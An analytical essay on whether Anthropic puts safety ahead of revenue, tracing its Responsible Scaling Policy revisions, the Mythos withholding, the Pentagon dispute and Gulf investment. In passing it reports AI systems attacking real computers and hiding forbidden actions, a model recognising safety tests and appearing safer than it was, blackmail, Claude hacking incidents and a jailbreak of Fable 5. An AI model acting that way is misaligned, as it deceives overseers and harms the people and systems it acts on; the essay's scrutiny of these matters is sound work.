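Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term project to understand neural networks completely. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less and less about it, a worry Pachocki raised at OpenAI. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to find out why Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

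A critic could see this as long-term safety research giving way to the needs of the current product. Altman and Brockman expressed a similar preference when Leike resigned, saying OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to make later ones safe. But if powerful AI is only a year or two away, as Amodei forecasts, research that takes ten years will come too late.

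Google DeepMind's interpretability team made much the same change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, announced it in December 2025. Companies with very different leaders moved in the same direction, so Amodei's background and his years as chief executive probably don't explain Anthropic's shift. Competition or the evidence about the models could explain it. OpenAI, however, broke up its team, while Anthropic kept its team together and gave it more urgent problems.

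### Safety research that sells

The technique that grew out of the 2017 paper by Legg, Leike, Amodei and their co-authors shows why safety research is hard to separate from product development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts their choices. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

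P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores.

This formula does not refer to safety. Training moves the model toward whatever answers people prefer, whether those are honest and harmless or flattering, and customers are likely to enjoy using it more in either case. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) describes training with human feedback as one of three pillars of the alignment research that Leike led at OpenAI. Leike also worked on ChatGPT, which turned this research into a hugely popular product.

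By July 2023, Leike and Sutskever were warning that reinforcement learning from human feedback would not work for superintelligence, because it depends on people being able to judge what the AI does. Anthropic later ran into a related limit with Claude 4. Most of the training meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless used human feedback on ordinary chats. Kutasov and colleagues think this was enough while people mainly used the models to chat, but left a gap once the models began using software tools on their own.

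Outsiders learn little about a company's priorities when it pays for this kind of research, because even a company that cared only about revenue would want to stop its model from blackmailing customers. Such a company would have less reason to publish evidence that its model can recognise a safety test, or that training had made an earlier model look safer than it was. Anthropic has published both, which is better evidence that it cares about the risk. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a reputation for candour also helps Anthropic recruit researchers.

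### What the counts miss

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and several universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178, or about 12.5%, as research on safety or reliability. That share combines companies and universities, so it isn't an estimate of any one company's effort. The companies concentrated on work done before release and neglected problems that appear once people are using the systems.

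Counts like this can also mislead because companies choose what to publish and often hold back capabilities research, as Anthropic did in its early years. If a company has 100 projects, 20 of them on safety, and publishes all 20 but only 5 of the others, 80% of its publications are about safety. If the number of other projects it publishes later rises to 20, the figure falls to 50%, although safety still makes up 20% of its projects. A count may also miss work that appears only on a separate site, such as Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, and it usually gives a short note the same weight as a year-long experiment.

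Safety grades cover more than publications. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used more varied outside testers. Anthropic did not come first in that category despite its research record. Overall, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. These grades measure safety practices, which a company can improve much faster than it can build a research programme. A company could test its current models very well and still do little to learn how to align their successors.

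Budgets would be more informative, but outsiders know little about them. OpenAI published its pledge but doesn't appear to have published its own account of how it spent the pledged resources. Anthropic publishes a great deal of research but doesn't seem to disclose what share of its staff or computing power goes to safety. Its results are enough to rule out the crudest version of commercial capture, in which a company stops paying for safety research once it has products to sell. They can't show whether Anthropic devotes a larger share to safety than OpenAI does, or whether that share has fallen as Anthropic has grown. For example, if 40 of its 160 employees worked on safety in 2023 and 400 of 4,000 did later, the number of safety staff would have risen tenfold while their share fell from 25% to 10%.

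Even a published percentage for safety research would mean little unless the company explained what it counted. A company that used 3% of its computing power for interpretability and similar research, and another 15% for training with human feedback, could report either 3% or 18%.

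## How Anthropic's promise to pause was rewritten

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, without ever having announced a pause under it. Every version of the policy is public, unlike the share of computing power Anthropic spends on safety, and the withdrawal was argued over at length. This makes it the best-documented test of a promise by former safety researchers.

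### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first RSP followed an approach that Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors on "Concrete Problems", was developing with the evaluation group now called METR. It was loosely based on the US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 covering the models of the day. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach ASL-3 if it could do half of a set of tasks related to surviving on its own, such as writing a simple computer worm.

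Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic needed the first, mostly security against theft, before it trained a model at that level, and the second before anyone used the model, including its own staff. For ASL-3, the second set included many hours of attempts by world-class experts to get dangerous help out of the model.

Anthropic also needed to notice a threshold before crossing it. It promised to test its models every three months and whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic aimed to design the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. If the danger began at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. In the worst case, a model would pass a test just below 100 units and be tested again just below 400,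 which is still a factor of 1.5 short of the danger.

If a test gave a warning, Anthropic could continue training only if the security measures were ready. Otherwise it would stop and investigate. It could replace a test that turned out to be too cautious. But if the model was close to the next level, training would not resume until the safeguards were in place, and if the model had already passed it, executives would block access to the model and consider deleting it. The central promise, printed in bold, was that Anthropic would "pause the scaling" of its models, delay releasing new ones, or both, whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow the safety rules. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to let customers keep using existing models during one.

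The policy's one explicit exception was that Anthropic might loosen its rules, after consulting governments, in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

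### Three smaller revisions

Version 2.0, from October 2024, tightened some rules and loosened others. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and asked for more internal criticism and outside advice. It stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required staff to make a positive case that a model was far from each threshold. But a model that showed signs of being able to survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, only further tests. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, and it dropped the factor of six because nobody could measure it reliably.

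Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had broken the letter of the first version in small ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic methods for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

The most important change in version 2.0 was to the exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, "Anthropic might lower its Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. In 2023, a rival's carelessness had not been an acceptable excuse. Anthropic left this change out of its list of the most notable ones, and described the update as maintaining its commitment not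 to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of the policy added a threshold for models that could help moderately well-funded states build weapons of mass destruction. It also dropped the promise to define each new safety level before building models at the level below. In the summary of that version, Anthropic still called it a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

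Version 2.2, released in May 2025, changed one footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that someone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that few employees could manage a theft. Later that month, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, safety testers had found that the model might help novices make biological weapons.

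The reasoning about insiders may well be right, but the timing is awkward. Karnofsky later wrote that some staff had understood the standard to require protection against skilled employees with authorised access, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. Under the 2023 policy, a company that couldn't meet a security standard in time was supposed to wait, but Anthropic changed the standard instead.

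### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide steps that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
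|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release | No general duty to pause |
| Protection against theft by states | Expected at higher safety levels | A recommendation for the industry |
| A model that could replace a junior AI researcher | A written case that the risks are acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Present ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, or something at least as strong |
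| Overall risk | Reports on particular thresholds and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | Fixed by the next threshold | A public roadmap that Anthropic can change |

The third row matters because Anthropic was close to the old threshold. Two weeks earlier, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. The new threshold was much higher. A model would have to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

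The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", although Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. By 2 April Anthropic had met two of the goals, by starting some ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on how long to keep user data. Neither is strong evidence yet, since starting a project is much easier than finishing it.

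Risk Reports look more valuable. They must cover Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve them. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the risks rivals create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve too. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model above the new research threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic can arrange reviews before they are required, and METR has since published one.

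An appendix contains what is left of the promise to delay. In all but its last case, the promise applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those above the new research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
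| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that costs no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix requires no delay when rivals are close and one of them is careless, the situation Anthropic cites as its reason for rewriting the policy. A conditional promise does have one advantage over the old one, which is that a rival might gain by stopping if it expects Anthropic to match its caution, whereas it gains nothing if it expects Anthropic to stop regardless. But a single careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the conditional promise, and companies know little about each other's unreleased models. Karnofsky himself thinks the appendix's benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

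### The revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it, and added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This tightened the policy because the trust no longer had to wait for a model to cross the highest threshold.

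In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model previously crossed it by giving significant help to a capable team, but now it must be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic says the new threshold describes the danger better, but it also seems harder to reach.

Version 3.4, the latest as of mid-August, took effect on 8 July. It requires Anthropic to disclose each cut it makes to a public Risk Report, but lets it share the complete report with as few as 200 employees instead of all regular staff. It also redefines the research threshold. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress, to two years of progress in one, and seems likely to speed it up further.

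AI could therefore do an enormous amount of research without crossing the threshold, if other causes slowed progress by as much as AI sped it up. Anthropic says this explicitly and argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating. Two months later, Amodei attributed a drastic speed-up to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic itself makes the measurement that determines whether this speed-up counts as a doubling.

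### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Kaplan gave the simplest reason in an interview with TIME, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). "It wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," he said, and unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that this was a U-turn. The policy gives the same argument, that a lone pause would leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Amodei had made a similar argument about countries a month earlier.

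This argument is reasonable, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause despite having strong and less cautious competitors. Anthropic does say that since then the US government has turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that dangerous capabilities have proved much harder to identify than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.

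Karnofsky led the rewrite, and his defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* relies heavily on this gap. The original idea was that crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other companies. But Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and nine months later, after a large controlled trial, still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. He thinks that if Anthropic had stopped all work at that point, it would have looked deluded and encouraged its rivals. He adds that the leader of a race is in the best position to propose ending it.

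Karnofsky also thinks the old policy was making Anthropic less honest with itself. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The safeguards would then probably have to stop state-backed thieves. He thought this was impossible in that time without something like a pause, perhaps for years, so declaring that a model had reached a threshold could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were safe enough, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision.

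That is a serious argument against a promise that carries such a heavy penalty. It is also an insider's account of commercial pressure on safety judgements. Removing the penalty makes it easier for the company to admit that a model is dangerous, but also to go ahead anyway.

Karnofsky says the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws, and that neither a sudden rise in risk nor fresh disappointment about regulation prompted it. But the flaws became urgent because the promise was about to require sacrifices from Anthropic. This doesn't show that he acted for financial reasons. He had helped METR design such policies in 2023, with exceptions for when rivals were careless, and he started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full-time. His views seem to have changed little in the job. Anthropic gave responsibility for the promise to someone who had never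 thought it should bind one company alone, which looks more like a selection effect than a drift in his priorities.

### Whether it was ever binding

Karnofsky writes that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Version 2.0 did, but the first version had only the emergency clause about a rogue state, and its footnote suggested the opposite. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes its previous policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description fits the first version better than the second, and it doesn't fit Karnofsky's account of either.

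However, Anthropic could always amend the policy. Its board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but nobody outside the company could block them, so Anthropic was bound to its promise only by the embarrassment of breaking it.

Many people took it more seriously than that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied them to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. While the first version was in force, Evan Hubinger answered a critic by quoting the sentence on pausing and calling the conditions very clear. In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, Hubinger says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka answers that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever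 it likes.

Habryka has the stronger argument here. In 2023 Anthropic itself called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints", and readers were entitled to believe it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, largely agrees. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was among those at fault.

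Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He doesn't think Anthropic should have paused just to keep its word, and he gives it credit for admitting the change before it had to. But he wants it to stop using the word "commitment" for things it only intends to do. He still expects the company to behave better than its worst rivals, and counts in its favour that it took a stand against the Department of War in the same weeks.

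Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, are less critical in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), though their first reaction was rather negative. They came to think that Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the last, because the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They also think the new reports on internal models are a real gain.

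Even so, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends the release won't have the same effect. Anthropic also now starts with weaker safeguards that it might raise if rivals are careful, instead of strong ones that it might lower if rivals were careless. Williams and Freund point out that it could have promised more on its own without giving up much, for example a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. This is their most useful criticism, because the argument about pausing alone doesn't explain why Anthropic left such promises out.

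### What it changed while it stood

The old policy affected what Anthropic built. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the RSP, the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers worked on Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy required that kind of protection. Other departments then had to run these filters cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and make sure that partners selling Claude used them too. Karnofsky was arguing for a weaker promise, so he had little reason to exaggerate what the stronger one had achieved.

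The first version also required Anthropic to keep prompts to ASL-3 models, and their responses, for at least 30 days. Anthropic described this as a safeguard almost three years before a similar rule came with Fable 5 in 2026. Ben Thompson thought the later rule was suspiciously good for business. It may be, but Anthropic had far fewer customers to learn from when it wrote the first version.

The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a large model. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many duller improvements. For the level after ASL-3, the policy hardly worked as an incentive. The requirements were so demanding and vague that staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope the requirements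 wouldn't apply soon.

The promise changed Anthropic's behaviour when the safeguards were difficult but manageable. Anthropic says it introduced the ASL-3 protections at reasonable cost. There is no sign that the promise made it give up a model or a lead over a rival, and it withdrew the promise before that could happen. This fits both Karnofsky's view that achievable goals work best and the critics' view that a company keeps its safety promises until they become a serious burden.

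### Whether outsiders could have seen it coming

In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, one reader had written by March 2025 that the policy didn't strictly require a pause, and that in practice Anthropic was unlikely to pause to wait for good enough safeguards. The reader also called Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading. After the rewrite, Yudkowsky said people should remember he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong asked where he had said so in advance, which was a reasonable question because a prediction deserves little credit without evidence of when it was made.

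The wider exception of October 2024 was the clearest public warning. Anyone who read it and expected at least one rival to be careless could work out that Anthropic might not pause. But the company continued to describe the policy as a commitment, and employees had much better information than the public. Thomas says that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and that near-final drafts were widely visible inside the company for at least three months before its release. Anthropic published version 2.1, which referred to a public commitment, a month after Karnofsky began pushing to remove the central promise.

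Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force Anthropic to pause, which makes it less likely that everyone inside the company knew the promise was hollow. Mowshowitz predicts that Anthropic will go ahead with almost any model short of an obvious disaster, and he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time at a significant cost.

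## Decisions where safety and revenue pulled apart

Anthropic's promise to pause never became very expensive to keep, so individual decisions are a better test of its priorities. In October 2026, Amodei argued publicly about which decisions should count in that test.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, responded to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress by asking what sort of company Anthropic really was and listing nine things from the past year that counted against it. Amodei thanked him for the scrutiny, agreed that some of the examples were mistakes, and listed choices that he said had cost Anthropic a lot commercially and made AI safer. Mowshowitz reproduces Amodei's reply and summarises both lists, which the table below sorts by subject.

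| Subject | Calvin's complaints | Amodei's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A team to design its own chips; $500 billion in deals for computing power; Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on automating AI research | Delaying Mythos |
| Safety rules | The rewritten RSP; a weaker compliance framework that doesn't bind internal use of models | Strict filters on biology; long public reports on models and risks |
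| Laws | The draft bill, which would override parts of state law | Support for California's SB 53; the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
| Governments | A letter to Congress playing down hacking by Claude; the remark "you can't do safety from second place" | The Pentagon dispute; support for export controls; no sales to companies based in China |
| Money | None | Giving 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund |

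Amodei called the activities behind the four complaints about speed ordinary business, and said they began before his September essay calling for pacing. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) supports him on the chips, since it appeared on 5 August, five weeks before the essay. But the timing only answers a charge of hypocrisy. Calvin was asking what Anthropic does, and a chip programme or a contract for computing power keeps adding to a company's capacity long after the company commits to it.

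Amodei defended the changes to the safety rules as necessary for flexibility. He took responsibility for the draft bill, the letter and the remark about second place, and said Anthropic could have handled them better. The letter had described the hacking incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and Anthropic later retreated from it. The letter is the most worrying item on Calvin's list, although no revenue directly depended on it, because Amodei's whole strategy relies on Anthropic reporting bad news about its own models accurately.

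His main reply was that the costly choices "far outweigh" the others. The two lists are hard to compare because most of Calvin's biggest items concern how fast Anthropic is moving, while most of Amodei's are particular sacrifices. A company can make all of those sacrifices and still speed up the race. The items on Amodei's list also differ in how much they cost Anthropic. Export controls on chips hold back its Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese government, and publishing an essay costs little unless lawmakers act on it.

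Anthropic's biology filters are a stronger example than they look. Amodei says the company has seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with dangerous biology, and has blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons. The filters annoy legitimate customers every day, and refused requests rarely make headlines, so publicity is an unlikely motive. It is less clear how much the filters cost, since Anthropic earlier described its first set of such protections as reasonably cheap.

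### What a costly act can show

A company can easily say that safety comes first even if it doesn't care about safety. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions whose sender would lose money, reputation or political standing by backing down. CSET wrote its report for governments trying to judge each other's intentions, but the idea also applies to companies.

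Suppose an act costs a company *C* in lost revenue and brings back *B* in other ways, such as a better reputation or easier recruitment. Its leaders value the safety benefit itself at *V*. They will go ahead if *V* + *B* is greater than *C*. An outsider who sees them go ahead can therefore conclude only that

*V* > *C* − *B*

Suppose, hypothetically, that a company gives up $500 million in sales and expects $400 million worth of goodwill in return. Its leaders must value the safety benefit at more than $100 million. If they expected $600 million worth of goodwill, the decision would be profitable even if they cared nothing about safety, so an outsider would learn nothing about how much they value it (*V*). A press release costs almost nothing (*C* is close to zero), so it proves little.

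Outsiders can often estimate *C* but have to guess at *B*. They also need to know what the leaders expected when they decided, which may be very different from what happened. *C* also depends on what the company could have done instead. If a regulator would have blocked a product anyway, a company gives up little by withholding it. Mowshowitz believes that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see, though he doesn't think any of the choices on Amodei's list was a scheme. Amodei concedes that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each choice.

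CSET distinguishes reducible costs, which the sender of a signal pays at the start but may offset later, from instalment costs, which it has to keep paying. The cost of a delay is usually reducible, because a customer who can't buy a model in April may still buy it in June. Losing a whole market for years is closer to an instalment cost, so it is better evidence of a company's priorities.

Signals can also become less informative. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how easily someone could send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how its meaning changes once there are perverse incentives to send it. The first company to withhold a model as too dangerous takes a real commercial risk. If it gets admiring headlines, the next company to withhold one can also expect good publicity, so the same act is weaker evidence that it cares about safety.

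### Holding back Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic described the model in internal documents as the most capable it had ever developed, and judged its ability to attack computer systems too advanced for a broad release. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and repair weaknesses before less careful developers had similar models.

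Anthropic opened general access in early June with Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, and limited the less restricted Mythos 5 to companies it had vetted. It therefore gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, a long time in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic could still recover much of that revenue, because customers who wanted the model in April could buy a version of it in June, unless a rival had won them over in the meantime.

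In return for delaying sales of Mythos, Anthropic got an enormous amount of attention. Masnick (2026) wrote that the announcement was probably something between the greatest marketing hype ever and an appropriate level of caution. People in the industry had told him that Mythos was good and useful but not magical. But a model can be dangerous in the wrong hands without being magical, and if Anthropic had expected to wait a year to sell it, the publicity would have been worth less to the company than the sales.

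A shortage of computing power could also have motivated Anthropic to withhold the model. Large models are expensive to run, and a company that can't serve every customer gives up less revenue by limiting access to a few. This is a guess, though the $500 billion in deals on Calvin's list suggests that Anthropic wanted far more computing power than it had. Withholding the model also protected the company from blame for what customers might have done with it.

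Events in June make the sacrifice look smaller still. Late on Friday 12 June, soon after the release, Anthropic shut off access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the Trump administration had placed export controls on them. Masnick reports that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, and that the government heard about it from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz treats the episode as proof that the government can already take a model down first and argue about it later. If officials were willing to do that to a version with safeguards, they might well have stopped a version without them in April, in which case *C* was much less than two months of sales.

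But Anthropic couldn't have been sure of that in April, so the decision still counts in its favour. The jailbreak also suggests the caution was well founded, and raises some doubt about whether two months was long enough.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic introduced a version of Claude for national security customers in June 2025 and the following month won a Defense Department contract worth an estimated $200 million. The dispute between them began in January 2026. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic would not allow two of them: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control.

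The Defense Department threatened to cancel Anthropic's contracts, and Amodei refused to back down. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk, which bars its products from Defense Department work. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department, without the limits Anthropic had wanted. An investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. abandoned plans to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic.

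Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different rules, and has won in one and lost in the other.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reasoning | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it | The department could reasonably doubt that Claude would be reliable |

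In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. Kelley (2026) summarises the finding as "unlawful retaliation" in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. This ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon says it stopped using Anthropic's products in September.

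The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had misread the law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind. Her point also applies to Ben Thompson's complaint that Anthropic wants the final say over how people use AI, which resembles the majority's fear. A company that announces its limits before signing behaves very differently from one that secretly alters its product afterwards.

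The $200 million contract was a modest loss, about a quarter of 1% of what Anthropic later raised by selling shares. The label threatened much larger losses, because military suppliers might have had to stop using Claude in that work, and potential investors could see that the government was hostile. Amodei may not have foreseen all of this in February, but the government had already threatened him when he refused, and he did not give way when the cost rose. The refusal is still costing Anthropic money, which makes it the most expensive item on his list that outsiders can check.

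An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai is less flattering. It describes Anthropic as one of the first frontier companies to move deeply into defence work, and argues that it used its limits on military use to build a reputation for responsibility and strengthen its market position. Employees' views may also have mattered. A critical essay, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, says Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to share its employees' values because it wants to keep their talent and loyalty. If Amodei had given in on surveillance, he might have lost researchers who were worth more to the company than the contract.

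Both motives are plausible, but neither is enough to explain the decision. A company that mainly wanted a good reputation could have gained much of it with less risk, for example by accepting vague wording and saying it had won a compromise. When Amodei refused, the threat was explicit and the gain in reputation was uncertain.

A bigger limitation is that the dispute concerned only two uses of Anthropic's model. The company gave up money to avoid them but accepted the rest of its military work. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue and powerful friends over a principle, but weaker evidence that they would slow down a model's development, because refusing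 the Pentagon did not put Anthropic behind its competitors in building the next one.

### Taking money from the Gulf

Both lists cover the year to October 2026, so neither includes a July 2025 decision in which Anthropic put funding ahead of principle. In a memo obtained by Wired, Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had argued for years that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Two months earlier, Anthropic had objected to an AI agreement between the Trump administration and Gulf states.

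Amodei wrote that taking investment from the Gulf would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the region because they would give authoritarian governments power over the technology. He also wanted the investors' stake to be purely financial. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September.

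A shareholder without a vote or a board seat can't copy a company's model or switch off its data centre. But the shareholder can still have influence if the company expects to need more of their money later.

The memo is unusually useful for judging Amodei's motives because he wrote it for employees. If his concern about authoritarian power were only for show, he would have had no need to dwell on it in a private message explaining why he was about to take the money. The memo is therefore evidence against bad faith. It also fits the argument about competition very well, since he named the pressure himself and said he was giving way to it.

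It also shows how much the belief in staying at the frontier can justify. If Anthropic does good only by being among the leaders, then anything it needs to stay there becomes a safety measure, including money from governments that Amodei considers dangerous. The argument did not justify everything, since he drew a line at data centres, but that line still left Anthropic free to take the money.

### The delay announced in November 2026

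On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had slowed its own work. News reports differed on what it had delayed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay in training, as did a TechCrunch article quoted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a pause in releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a release.

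Amodei's essay describes several separate measures, and the six weeks apply only to training.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the model's weights and better alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | The filters were below the standard it wanted |
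| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model and strengthened controls | Risks from the company's own use |
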